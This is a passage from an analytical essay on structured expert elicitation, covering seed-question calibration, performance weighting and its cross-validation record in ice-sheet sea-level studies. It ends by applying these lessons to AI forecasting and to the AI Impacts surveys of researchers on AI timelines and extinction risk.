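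The survey had four seed questions, and Bamber and Aspinall say they would have liked more. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues reprint one of the four in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgement*, the supplement to the 2019 study. Experts had to estimate the average climatic balance of Iceland's nine main ice caps in 2009/2010, in kilograms per square metre. The climatic balance is roughly the snow an ice cap gains minus the ice it loses to melting. In a typical target question, from a follow-up study, experts had to estimate how much runoff from Greenland would contribute to sea level by 2100 if the world warmed by 3 °C. Both questions involve melting ice, but the target question is about how a far larger mass of ice behaves in a climate that does not exist yet, so its answer, unlike the seed question's, can't be looked up in a table of measurements.

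Four seeds provide very little information about an expert. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges miss half the time, with one of the four true values in each bin. Then 2N·I(s;p) is about 4.1 and the calibration score is 0.25, high enough to pass any conventional test. An expert who did equally badly on sixteen seeds, with four true values in each bin, would score about 0.001.

### The argument over pooling so few experts

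De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, reanalysed the 2013 answers, some of which they read off the published graphs by eye. They objected first to the steps between the experts' answers and the headline figure. Bamber and Aspinall had three quantiles for each ice sheet and needed a full distribution, so they fitted a lognormal curve, which has a long upper tail. De Vries and van de Wal write such a curve as

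Y = τ + e^X

where Y is the rate of sea-level rise, X follows a normal distribution and τ is the lowest possible rate. Nobody had asked the experts for a lowest possible rate, and τ has its largest effect at the top of the distribution. Choosing τ so that each curve passed exactly through the three quantiles moved the 95th percentile of the total from 84 cm to 117 cm. Setting it to −3 mm a year for every ice sheet gave 70 cm. The total also depended on an assumption that the rate would rise in a straight line from 2010 to 2100, and a slow start followed by a late acceleration would make it smaller.

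De Vries and van de Wal also objected that weighting hid how much the experts disagreed. For both Antarctic ice sheets, the performance-weighted 95th percentile lay outside the middle half of the experts' own estimates. A few experts with very high estimates had received relatively high weights. De Vries and van de Wal instead gave every expert equal weight, fitted a curve to the spread of answers for each quantile, and drew from those curves thousands of times. The median result for the 95th percentile was 53 cm, with an interquartile range of 38 to 77 cm.

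Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. They explained that de Vries and van de Wal were mistaken in thinking the weights used the experts' ratings of their own expertise, which the survey had collected but the analysts had not used. They also argued that the "consensus" method amounted to averaging quantiles, which performs badly. If one expert is sure the rise will be between 0 and 10 cm and another is sure it will be between 90 and 100 cm, averaging their quantiles gives a range of 45 to 55 cm, which both consider impossible. Across 33 panels, including the 2013 one, a conventional test at the 5% level would reject the averaged quantiles as inaccurate in 18 cases.

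The reply is right about quantile averaging but only partly right about de Vries and van de Wal. Its algebra assumes that their fit returned a single average for each quantile, but they describe sampling from the whole spread of answers. Their 53 cm is still the wrong number for most purposes, because it is a typical expert's high-end figure, and a coastal planner needs the level that, according to the panel as a whole, has a one-in-twenty chance of being exceeded. Equal weighting does not necessarily produce low figures. In the follow-up study, an equal-weighted average of nine experts' distributions had a 95th percentile of 112 cm, against 72 cm with performance weighting.

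Bamber and colleagues replied that their software had not required a separate choice of τ, but they accepted that other curves were possible. De Vries and van de Wal's objection to the fitted curves therefore still holds, as does their conclusion that the experts' answers are consistent with anything from 70 to 120 cm. Part of their complaint about the weights also holds. Bamber and colleagues defended performance weighting with results from many other panels, but those results cannot show that four seeds were enough to identify the right experts in this one.

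### The 2018 workshops

Thirteen experts met in Washington in January 2018 and nine near London in February, each group for two days. Another nine declined the invitation or could not attend. The experts estimated snowfall, runoff and the discharge of ice into the sea for each ice sheet in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They considered two scenarios, in which warming levels off in 2100 at either 2 °C or 5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. The analysts specified temperatures instead of emissions so that the experts would not also have to guess how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. An AI elicitation could similarly specify, for example, how much computing power developers have.

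The groups discussed the target questions, then each expert answered alone, which took six to eight hours in all. On the second day they saw provisional combined results and could revise their answers, but few did. The design also addressed several earlier criticisms. The experts judged cumulative amounts, so nobody had to convert rates into totals, and the analysts spread probability evenly between the stated quantiles instead of fitting lognormal curves.

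The sixteen seeds all concerned quantities in the experts' own field whose values the analysts could establish. A briefing note told the experts that such questions preferably concern measurements due soon, but can also combine existing data in unfamiliar ways. The analysts removed two experts who had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline, which left twenty. Their calibration scores ranged from 0.52 down to about one in 70 million. The expert with the best calibration score had the lowest information score on the seeds. The highest information score belonged to an expert whose calibration score was about 0.000007, a clear sign of overconfidence.

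Eight experts, six from the Washington workshop and two from the London one, reached the cut-off of 0.01. According to Resources' *Iceman Cometh*, a commentary on the study, the usual pass rate at that level is 40%. Two of the eight together received 58% of the total weight, and the two from London together received 12%. The best-scoring combination required a cut-off that would have kept only the top two experts, but Bamber and colleagues set a lower one so that both workshops would count.

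The table shows how this changed the forecast for 2100 under 5 °C of warming. The figures are centimetres of sea-level rise from ice sheets, before the analysts added about 8 cm for the rate of loss in 2000–2010. The first two rows assume that the ice sheets and their processes are independent of one another and the last two do not, so only rows within the same pair can be compared fairly.

| Combination | 5% | Median | 95% |
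|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty experts, equal weighting | 12 | 81 | 177 |
| Top two experts, performance weighting | 1 | 51 | 130 |
| Top eight experts, equal weighting | −1 | 46 | 179 |
| Top eight experts, performance weighting | −1 | 43 | 170 |

Once the analysts had chosen the eight experts, weighting them by performance made little difference, but leaving experts out had a much larger effect. Cutting the panel from twenty experts to two lowered the median by more than a third, so the excluded experts tended to expect more sea-level rise than those who stayed.

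As at Kolumbo, an expert could also score well on the seeds and still misread a target question. Four experts answered the discharge questions with the total volume of ice entering the sea, including ice that already displaces seawater and so does not raise the sea level. One of the four had a high calibration score and a large weight. The analysts noticed the ambiguity at the second workshop and corrected that expert's Antarctic figures with the help of an ice-sheet model.

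### What the experts forecast

With the baseline included, the median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 26 cm under 2 °C of warming and 51 cm under 5 °C, with 95th percentiles of 81 and 178 cm. Bamber and colleagues then added the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of smaller glaciers and changes in water stored on land. Under 5 °C, which they consider close to unchecked emissions, the 90% range for total sea-level rise by 2100 was 62 to 238 cm. By 2200, the median for the ice sheets alone was 1.3 metres and the 95th percentile was 7.5 metres.

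These upper figures depend heavily on whether extreme losses happen together. If the three ice sheets were independent, the chance that all of them would exceed their 95th percentiles would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If they always moved together, it would be one in twenty. In 2013 the analysts assumed correlations between the ice sheets, but in 2018 they asked the experts, for example, how likely one process would be to exceed its 95th percentile if another had exceeded its own. An ordinary correlation can miss this link between extremes, because two glaciers may respond separately to local weather in most years and still both lose huge amounts of ice under strong warming. Modelling the dependence raised the estimates by roughly 15%. For 2300 under 5 °C of warming, the 95th percentile rose from 8.2 to 9.7 metres.

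The seed questions tested only the experts' quantiles, so no score showed how well they judged dependence. The analysts still weighted each expert's dependence judgements based on performance on quantiles, so Hanea and Nane's warning that an expert who is good at one may not be good at the other applies here.

Between the two studies, the experts became less certain. In 2013, their 90% range spanned 74 cm for about 3.5 °C of warming. In 2018, before the baseline was added, it spanned 78 cm for only 2 °C and 171 cm for 5 °C. Bamber and colleagues think the ranges widened because research had shown glaciologists how complicated the problem was. A standing AI panel should expect that its ranges might also widen as the field learns more.

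### How later work used the results

The IPCC's Fifth Assessment, published between the two studies, estimated that ice sheets would probably add 6 to 35 cm to sea level by 2100 under high emissions. The 2018 experts' equivalent upper figure was 94 cm. *Iceman Cometh* attributes the difference partly to the IPCC's reliance on consensus, because groups agree more easily about likely outcomes than unlikely ones. The IPCC gave only the range from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, so nobody can compare the two estimates at the 95th.

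In 2022 Bamber and colleagues put the chance of more than two metres of total sea-level rise by 2100 at about 10% under 5 °C of warming, and called this comparable with the high-end scenario in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment. The agreement only modestly supports their estimate, because the projections draw on much of the same research. Bamber and colleagues also published the probabilities decade by decade, so that planners could choose a level of risk to suit what they were protecting. They used the experts' explanations to identify where research would help most. For this century, the main uncertainties were surface melting in Greenland and the ice shelves that hold back West Antarctica's glaciers.

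### Testing judgement without testing the mechanism

In their reply to de Vries and van de Wal, Bamber and colleagues conceded that measurements might never validate the models, but added that "we can validate the experts who assess the uncertainties". Sixteen seed questions can do this in one sense, by checking whether an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time for quantities already measured, but they can't test the expert's judgment that ice cliffs will collapse.

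Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. For any disputed mechanism,

odds after seeing the seed answers = odds before × (probability of those answers if the mechanism is real ÷ probability of those answers if it is not)

Iceland's ice caps would have had about the same mass balance in 2009–10 whether or not Antarctic ice cliffs are unstable, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Two glaciologists could give identical answers to every seed question, receive identical weights and still disagree by metres about sea level in 2200 because only one believes the cliffs are unstable.

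UKRI's *Constraining projections of ice sheet instabilities and future sea level rise*, a British research funder's summary of a project, states that no ice-sheet instability has occurred since observations began. That may be slightly too strong, since Bamber and colleagues note that part of West Antarctica may already be retreating irreversibly. But nobody has observed such a retreat through to its end, so a seed question about one would have no answer yet.

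The East Antarctic forecasts for 2200 under 5 °C of warming can depend heavily on an untested belief. The 95th percentile was 45 cm when the analysts optimised the weights within the Washington panel and 398 cm when they combined the eight experts from both workshops, while the median was 6 cm in both cases. Results on the seed questions gave almost no reason to prefer the stricter cut-off to the looser one, since the resulting combinations scored 0.49 and 0.48 across both panels. The choice mattered most in the upper tail, where most of the danger lay and the evidence from the seed questions was weakest.

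A shared belief about a mechanism can also shift a whole field's estimates in the same direction. Bamber and colleagues thought their high figures probably came partly from recent work on ice cliffs. In 2016 the first continent-wide simulation to include collapsing cliffs had put Antarctica's contribution by 2100 at 105 cm. Rob DeConto, who co-wrote that study, was one of the experts in Washington. In 2021 DeConto and others published new simulations in which even the 95th percentile was 60 cm. Nobody could have used seed questions in 2018 to anticipate this revision, because the experts were responding reasonably to a theory that later changed, not being overconfident about measurements.

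One survey question addressed mechanism directly by asking how likely it was that the recent ice loss was a long-term trend rather than natural fluctuation. With equal weighting, the panel's average was about 60% in both 2010 and 2012. With performance weighting, it was 34% and then 50%. By 2018, 18 of the 22 experts thought the acceleration in Greenland was largely or entirely due to outside causes such as warming, so for Greenland the equally weighted average had been closer to later opinion. This comparison gives no sign that the experts who scored well on measured quantities had the better theory, but it is weak evidence because later opinion may be wrong, the experts were still divided over West Antarctica, and the early weights came from only four seed questions.

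### The wider gap in AI

Glaciologists know that ice sheets can collapse. Around 14,500 years ago, the sea rose by 8 to 15 metres over a few centuries, which must have involved an instability in one or more ice sheets. Glaciologists disagree about which ice is vulnerable and how much warming would make it collapse. In AI, people who worry about catastrophe disagree with those who don't about whether the mechanism exists at all.

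The seed questions are also less closely related to the target questions for AI than for ice sheets. The Icelandic and Greenland questions both concern ice mass, and the same physics of melting applies to each, but nothing comparable links AI test scores to human extinction.

The nearest AI equivalent of an ice-sheet instability is a possible feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, which suggests that the first part of this loop is already operating. As with the retreat in West Antarctica, seeing it begin does not show how far it will go. If the AI feedback loop is strong, researchers might be able to measure it within a year or two. Glaciologists, by contrast, will wait decades for observations that distinguish the two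 warming scenarios, because the median forecasts of total sea-level rise under them differ by only 4 cm in 2050 and by 42 cm in 2100.

An AI elicitation could separate the two kinds of uncertainty by asking experts to forecast each target twice, once assuming the disputed mechanism is real and once assuming it is not. Experts would separately give the probability that the mechanism is real. The analyst could then use performance weighting for the conditional forecasts, where skill at setting ranges plausibly helps, and report the full spread of opinion on the mechanism unweighted, because the performance scores have no bearing on it.

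## Does performance on seed questions carry over? The record of past studies

The AI field has no record that could show whether good scores on seed questions predict good forecasts on targets, but other fields do. Cooke and his colleagues at Delft kept the experts' answers from past studies, and by 2006 the TU Delft database held 45 studies, each with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions. Later studies had more money and more uniform designs. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analyses 49 of these later studies, which contain 580 seed questions in total. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* lists airport safety, food prices after Brexit, invasive carp and geopolitics among the subjects.

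Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain that researchers can seldom check which weighting came closer to the true answers to the target questions, because clients commission these studies when nobody can observe the target. Nearly all the evidence therefore concerns how well performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others.

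### Scoring a panel on the questions that set its weights

The simplest comparison scores the combined forecast on the seed questions as if it were an expert, once with performance weighting and once with equal weighting. The usual measure is the combined score, which is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. Performance weighting won in all but one, and its combined score was on average 3.4 times as high. (This and the other average ratios below are geometric means, which stop a few huge ratios from dominating.)

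This comparison favours performance weighting, because the seed questions used to score the forecasts also set the weights. If twenty equally good experts answer ten seed questions, one of them will do best by luck. If an analyst then gives that expert all the weight, the combined forecast will look excellent on those ten questions but be no better than anyone else's on an eleventh. The classical model makes this worse by trying every cut-off and keeping the one that scores best.

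The remedy is cross-validation. The analyst uses some of the seeds to set the weights and tests the weighted panel on the rest.

### What happened on held-out seeds

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, was the first to ask how the method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested the panel on the removed question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of the 14 studies. A fair coin would give a result at least that good about 21% of the time, so this doesn't show an advantage.

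In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) checked half of Clemen's figures and found them correct, but argued that removing seed questions one at a time biases the test against performance weighting. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, the two have done equally well and get equal weights, so the panel gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses are four times as probable under the first expert's forecasts as under the second's. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the panel now gives heads 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, which leaves 32% for the missing tail. If the analyst removes a head instead, the panel gives that head 32%. Over all ten tosses, the panel therefore gives the actual outcomes about a hundredth of the probability that equal weighting would.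 The example demonstrates the bias, but its weights are simpler than the classical model's, so it doesn't show how large the bias was in Clemen's studies.

Cooke instead took the 13 usable studies with at least 16 seed questions, split each set of questions in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 tests. Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is 0.0047, which is still small.

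In 2014 Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues tried every possible split of the seeds in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke later corrected minor errors in Eggstaff's code and applied it to their 33 studies. They counted only the splits that used 80% of the seeds to set the weights, because using fewer would make the weights too erratic to resemble those of the full study. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose eight for the weights and two for the test. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi then added 16 more studies, for a total of 49.

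| Analysis | Test | Performance weighting better | Average ratio of combined scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One seed removed at a time | 9 of 14 studies | – |
| Cooke | Each half predicts the other | 20 of 26 tests | – |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies | 2.25 |
| Colson and Cooke | 80% of seeds set the weights | 26 of 33 studies | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 80% of seeds set the weights | 42 of 49 studies | 1.63 |

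If the two weightings were equally good, the chance of 42 or more wins in 49 would be about one in five million. Lin and Cheng also removed seeds one at a time in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), but found no significant difference across 40 studies, according to Colson and Cooke. Colson and Cooke object that Lin and Cheng's earlier figures differ widely from those in the database, and that different teams' programs give inconsistent results. Cooke or his co-authors produced all of the favourable results in the table, so an independent replication with checked code would be valuable.

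### Where the advantage comes from

Performance weighting does better than equal weighting on held-out seed questions because it gives narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, its average calibration score on these questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither score is bad. But performance weighting roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to halving the width of the 90% range. If equal weighting gave a range of 2030 to 2070 for some event, performance weighting might give a range of about twenty years.

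Two held-out seeds are a weak check on whether the narrower range is justified. The calibration score is 0.94 if one true value falls just below the panel's median and the other just above, but 0.36 if both fall just above. A score this noisy can barely detect ranges that are somewhat too narrow, while the information score still increases by the full amount when ranges narrow. Larger test sets would detect excessive narrowness better, but they leave fewer seeds for setting the weights. When Colson and Cooke used half the seeds for each purpose, performance weighting did better in 22 of the 33 studies and the average ratio fell to 1.28.

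The ratio also varied widely between studies. When 80% of the seeds were used to set the weights, it was 7.5 for a study of errors by flight crews and 0.44 for one on the effectiveness of surgical procedures. The Great Lakes study, whose seeds were all domain predictions, was close to even at 1.02, and an ice-sheet panel with eleven seeds scored 0.88. The best predictor of which studies would do well was the calibration of the best expert. In the larger set, the average ratio was 2.1 when that expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was below. The number of experts and the number of seeds were not predictive. Performance weighting therefore helps most when the panel contains someone very well calibrated, which the analyst cannot know before asking the questions.

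Cooke and colleagues also compared single-number forecasts. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as taking the median of the performance-weighted distribution. They call this a 65% reduction in error, but going from 1.65 to 1 is a 39% reduction. Most of the gain came from taking the median of a combined distribution instead of averaging medians. With equal weights, that change cut the error by a factor of 1.46, which leaves a factor of about 1.13 for performance weighting. Even that smaller gain appears to have been calculated on the same seed questions that set the weights. An AI survey that collects whole distributions could get the larger gain without seed questions.

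### Whether experts differ by more than luck

Cross-validation has to divide a small set of seeds in two. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke devised a test that uses all the seeds at once, and Cooke and colleagues apply it to the 49 studies. The test checks whether the differences between experts could be due to luck, such as tiredness or an unfamiliar question.

For a panel of fifteen experts and ten seed questions, a computer shuffles the fifteen answers to each question and deals them out to fifteen imaginary experts, so that each has a mix of real experts' answers. If the real experts differ only by luck, the imaginary panel's scores should look much like the real panel's. But if a few experts are consistently good, shuffling will spread their answers across the imaginary panel, and its highest scores should be lower than the real panel's.

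The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each study. If luck were the whole explanation, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Other measures, such as the best score and the spread of scores, gave similar results. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might still be an adequate explanation in about a fifth of the studies.

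This is good evidence that some experts answer a set of seed questions consistently better than others, but it does not show that the consistency comes from skill at judging uncertainty. If the answer to every seed question in a set is higher than most experts expected, someone who habitually guesses high will do well on all of them, and shuffling will remove that person's advantage just as it would a skilled forecaster's.

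### The critics' case

Clemen also asked whether the weights give experts a reason to be honest about each variable. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The calibration score is not proper for individual questions, because it depends on the pattern of hits and misses across the whole set. An expert who knew the answers to all ten seed questions and gave honest ranges would capture every true value and score at most 0.55. The same expert could score 0.83 by deliberately placing one range too high and another too low.

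Cooke's proof that experts score best by answering honestly applies to a long run of questions, and ten are too few. But he argues that scoring each question separately rewards the wrong thing. In his example, two forecasters each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, using probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. For the first forecaster, it rains on 5% of the days given 5%, 15% of the days given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on the others. The quadratic score, a common proper rule, gives the first forecaster 0.665 and the second 0.835, although the second's probabilities are far from the actual frequencies of rain.

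The example is less damaging than Cooke suggests. A client who needs to know how wide a range should be has reason to care about frequencies, even though anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer the second forecaster, who separated the wet days from the dry ones perfectly. The chance to cheat matters only if experts already know some of the answers, and using domain predictions as seed questions prevents that.

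The weights also depend heavily on which seeds the analyst chooses. Cooke reports that removing one of ten seeds often changes the combined forecast's calibration score by a factor of two or three. For the 2018 ice-sheet study, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with each of the 560 possible sets of 13 seeds from its 16, using the cut-off that scored best each time. Eight of the twenty experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had a weight of zero with some sets and 100% with others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but not the particular weights of any one study.

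The most serious objection for AI is that cross-validation tests performance weighting on more seed questions, not on the targets. The same analyst wrote the held-out seeds at the same time as the others, their answers can be found, and the experts answered them in the same sitting. Cooke and colleagues accept that if the differences between experts were peculiar to the seed questions, the results of cross-validation might not extend to the targets. This may not matter much in a study whose targets resemble its seeds. But we can't infer from 42 wins out of 49 on held-out questions about present quantities how often performance weighting would win on questions about the world in 2060.

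### Seeds that share a surprise

Seeds can also be too similar. The calibration score assumes that they are independent, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several places or years. In one study of political violence, for example, eight of the 21 seeds were the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, one for each of eight regions. A worldwide surge in terrorism would have raised many of these numbers together. An expert whose ranges were the right width for each region could then have missed most of them and received a very poor score because of one unexpected event.

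Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, defends independence as a "desideratum of the problem owner", meaning that clients want experts who would not need to widen their ranges after seeing the first few answers. This is reasonable when experts are simply overconfident, but less so when one surprise affects several answers, since even an ideal forecaster would learn something about terrorism in one region from a surge in another.

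In October 2026, Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts to measure how much correlation between seed questions distorts calibration scores. The seeds were points scattered over a square, and errors were more strongly correlated at points that were closer together. About 5% of these experts should score below 0.05. The table shows the percentage that did when the correlation faded over a short distance and when it extended across much of the square.

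| Seeds | Independent | Short-range dependence | Long-range dependence | Effective number of seeds, long-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 6 |
| 30 | 5.2% | 12.8% | 39.1% | 10 |
| 50 | 5.9% | 18.7% | 57.1% | 11 |
| 100 | 6.1% | 29.0% | 68.4% | 13 |

Adding seeds makes the problem worse, because the formula counts every new one in full although each adds little new information. The last column gives the effective number of seeds, which is how many independent ones would carry the same information:

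effective number of seeds = number of seeds ÷ design effect

The design effect is 1 for independent seeds and grows as the seeds become more alike. A simple correction is to divide the calibration statistic by the design effect. Calleo shows that this is the same as lowering the "power" of the calibration test, as Aspinall did on Montserrat. If the design effect is 2, the right setting is half power. Hanea and Nane advise analysts to lower the power only when comparing studies with different numbers of seeds. Calleo's result gives analysts a second reason to lower it and a way to choose the setting without looking at which experts benefit.

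Calleo estimated the design effect in three real studies whose seeds covered several regions and periods. The 21 seeds on political violence provided about as much information as 11 independent seeds would. The 18 seeds on terrorism and conflict were equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and the 20 on oil and economic growth to about 11. These estimates depend on how the analyst models the similarity between questions. For political violence, other reasonable choices gave estimates from 8 to 15.

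All fifteen experts on political violence originally scored below 0.001, and even after the scores were corrected, only the best came close to the conventional threshold of 0.05. In the oil study, the correction raised the leading expert's score from 0.011 to 0.107, which is above that threshold.

Most published studies do not record enough about their seeds for such an estimate, so Calleo recalculated the scores in 45 studies from the database under assumed design effects. With no correction, 75% of the 453 experts scored below 0.05. Assuming a design effect of 2 reduced this to 53%. The weights changed less, because the same experts usually still ranked highest. But even a design effect of 1.25 moved more than 5% of the weight in 29% of the studies. A design effect of 2 did so in 44%, and changed which expert had the most weight in 9%.

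The corrected scores were fairer but did not produce better forecasts. In a further simulation, Calleo tested weighted panels on new questions and compared their errors with those of equally weighted panels. With strong dependence and half the experts miscalibrated, the ordinary weights reduced the error by 17% and the corrected weights by 14%. The ordinary scores penalized all the experts too heavily, but they penalized the miscalibrated ones most. The choice of cut-off mattered more than the correction. Both reductions came from weights without a cut-off. When Calleo chose the cut-off in the usual way, which left nearly all the weight with one or two experts, the ordinary weights reduced the error by only 4%.

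The dependence also weakens the evidence from cross-validation. If a surge in terrorism raised the numbers in every region, it raised them in both the seeds that set the weights and the seeds held back for the test, so experts who guessed high will look good on both. Calleo therefore recommends keeping related seeds on the same side of the split. The 42 wins in 49 studies come from splits that did not keep related seeds together, so they may overstate how well performance carries over to questions with different surprises.

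If the truth is higher than an expert expected on nearly every seed question, the expert may tend to guess low, or a single unusual event may have raised the true values. No statistical method can fully distinguish these explanations using one set of answers. Calleo notes that both fit the same data, and that only outside information, such as the history of the same quantities, can separate them.

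### A limit on what more seeds can add

If all the seeds in a set share a driver, there is a limit to how much information they can carry, however many the analyst writes. Let N be the number of seeds and ρ the smallest correlation between any two of them. For experts who give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, Calleo shows that:

design effect ≥ 1 + 0.271 × (N − 1) × ρ

The factor of 0.271 appears because sorting the true values into four bins discards detail, and some of the resemblance between seeds disappears with it. Dividing N by this expression and letting N grow without limit gives the ceiling:

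effective number of seeds < 3.684 ÷ ρ

If the smallest correlation is 0.25, the ceiling is about 15 effective seeds, and if it is 0.5, the ceiling is about 7. Practical studies fall below these ceilings. With 20 seeds, the same inequality allows at most about 9 effective seeds at a correlation of 0.25 and about 6 at 0.5.

The correlation here is between surprises, not between the quantities themselves. If two quantities rise together every year and the experts expect it, their answers contain no shared surprise. Well-informed experts therefore tend to have a larger effective number of seeds than poorly informed experts do on the same questions. The formula also assumes that the surprises, once converted to a common scale, follow a joint normal distribution. Calleo's corrections make the same assumption, and they worked much less well in simulations where a shared shock made all the outcomes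 more extreme instead of moving them in the same direction.

The ceiling applies only if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least ρ. If one seed is independent of the rest, the smallest correlation is zero and the formula gives no limit. But adding one independent seed to twenty near-duplicates would hardly change the information in the set, because the design effect depends on all the pairs. A substantially larger effective number requires many seeds whose outcomes have different causes.

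## The AI Impacts surveys: thousands of researchers and no calibration questions

The panels in the Delft database had at most 77 experts, and the analysts tested all of them. The most widely quoted forecasts of advanced AI come from much larger, untested groups. Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. None of these surveys included seed questions, but respondents did estimate when AI would reach various milestones, some of which it has since reached.

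### The four surveys

The results of the 2024 survey came out in September 2026, nearly two years after the researchers answered. The title of AI Impacts' paper, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, goes on to describe their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which can't be right, because its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

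One of the 2024 forecasts was wrong almost as soon as it was published. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. AI had solved one by the month the results appeared. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize.

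The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and the 2022 survey had 738, all of whom had published at two machine-learning conferences. For 2023, Grace's team invited about 20,000 authors from six publication venues. The central question in each survey was when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the accompanying instruction: "Think feasibility, not adoption." High-level machine intelligence is therefore a capability milestone, like those of the AI Futures Project, and differs from transformative AI.

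In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 37 years. A year later, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming nothing disrupted science. The date for a 50% chance was now 13 years earlier.

The answers about catastrophe have changed much less. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent in 2016 gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and a 20% chance that it would be extremely good. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% again in 2022 and 2023. In 2016, 29% of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, one possible route to catastrophe, was probably correct, and 50% thought it probably was not.

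From 2022 Grace's team also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *FAQ* sets out the three versions of the question used in 2023. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI advances would ever cause this, a 5% chance that they would do so within a hundred years, and a 10% chance that it would happen because humans could not control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the third probability should be no higher than the first. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Still, a client who wanted a figure for the risk could get one twice as high by choosing the narrower question.

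AI Impacts says it is unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind, and suspects that many were thinking of something other than literal extinction. Critics have also asked whether people who write 5% mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues reported in 2023 that one group of respondents gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower after seeing examples of rare events and being asked for odds in the form "1-in-X". AI Impacts replies that someone who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to write a whole number would put 0 or 1, not 5. Seed questions could test this. Of a hundred unrelated events that researchers each gave a 5% chance, about five should happen if they meant 5%, and almost certainly none if they meant one in a million.

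### Whether worried researchers answered more often

About 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. Half of them put the risk of extinction or a similar outcome at 5% or more, so only about 7.5% of those invited are known to hold this view. Critics suspect that people who already worry about AI were more willing to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the separate concern that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the timelines too short.

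AI Impacts has good answers to the first suspicion. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and most respondents received $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, which means few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because of a long-standing fear of AI, but their median was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the subject.

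Some participation bias remains. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and gave higher estimates of risk. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecasts more alarming, the opposite of what most critics expect. AI Impacts can only make these comparisons for characteristics it can look up, which don't include the opinions of the 85% who never replied.

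Seed questions would not fill this gap, because nonrespondents would not answer them either, but the answers could show whether groups that respond at different rates also differ in accuracy. If women turned out to be better calibrated than men, for example, their low response rate would matter more than one would expect from the number of women alone.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

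In every survey, AI Impacts has asked about timing in two ways. Half the respondents receive a fixed probability and supply the year, such as the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being feasible. The other half receive a fixed number of years and supply the probability. Both versions measure the same belief, so the answers should agree.

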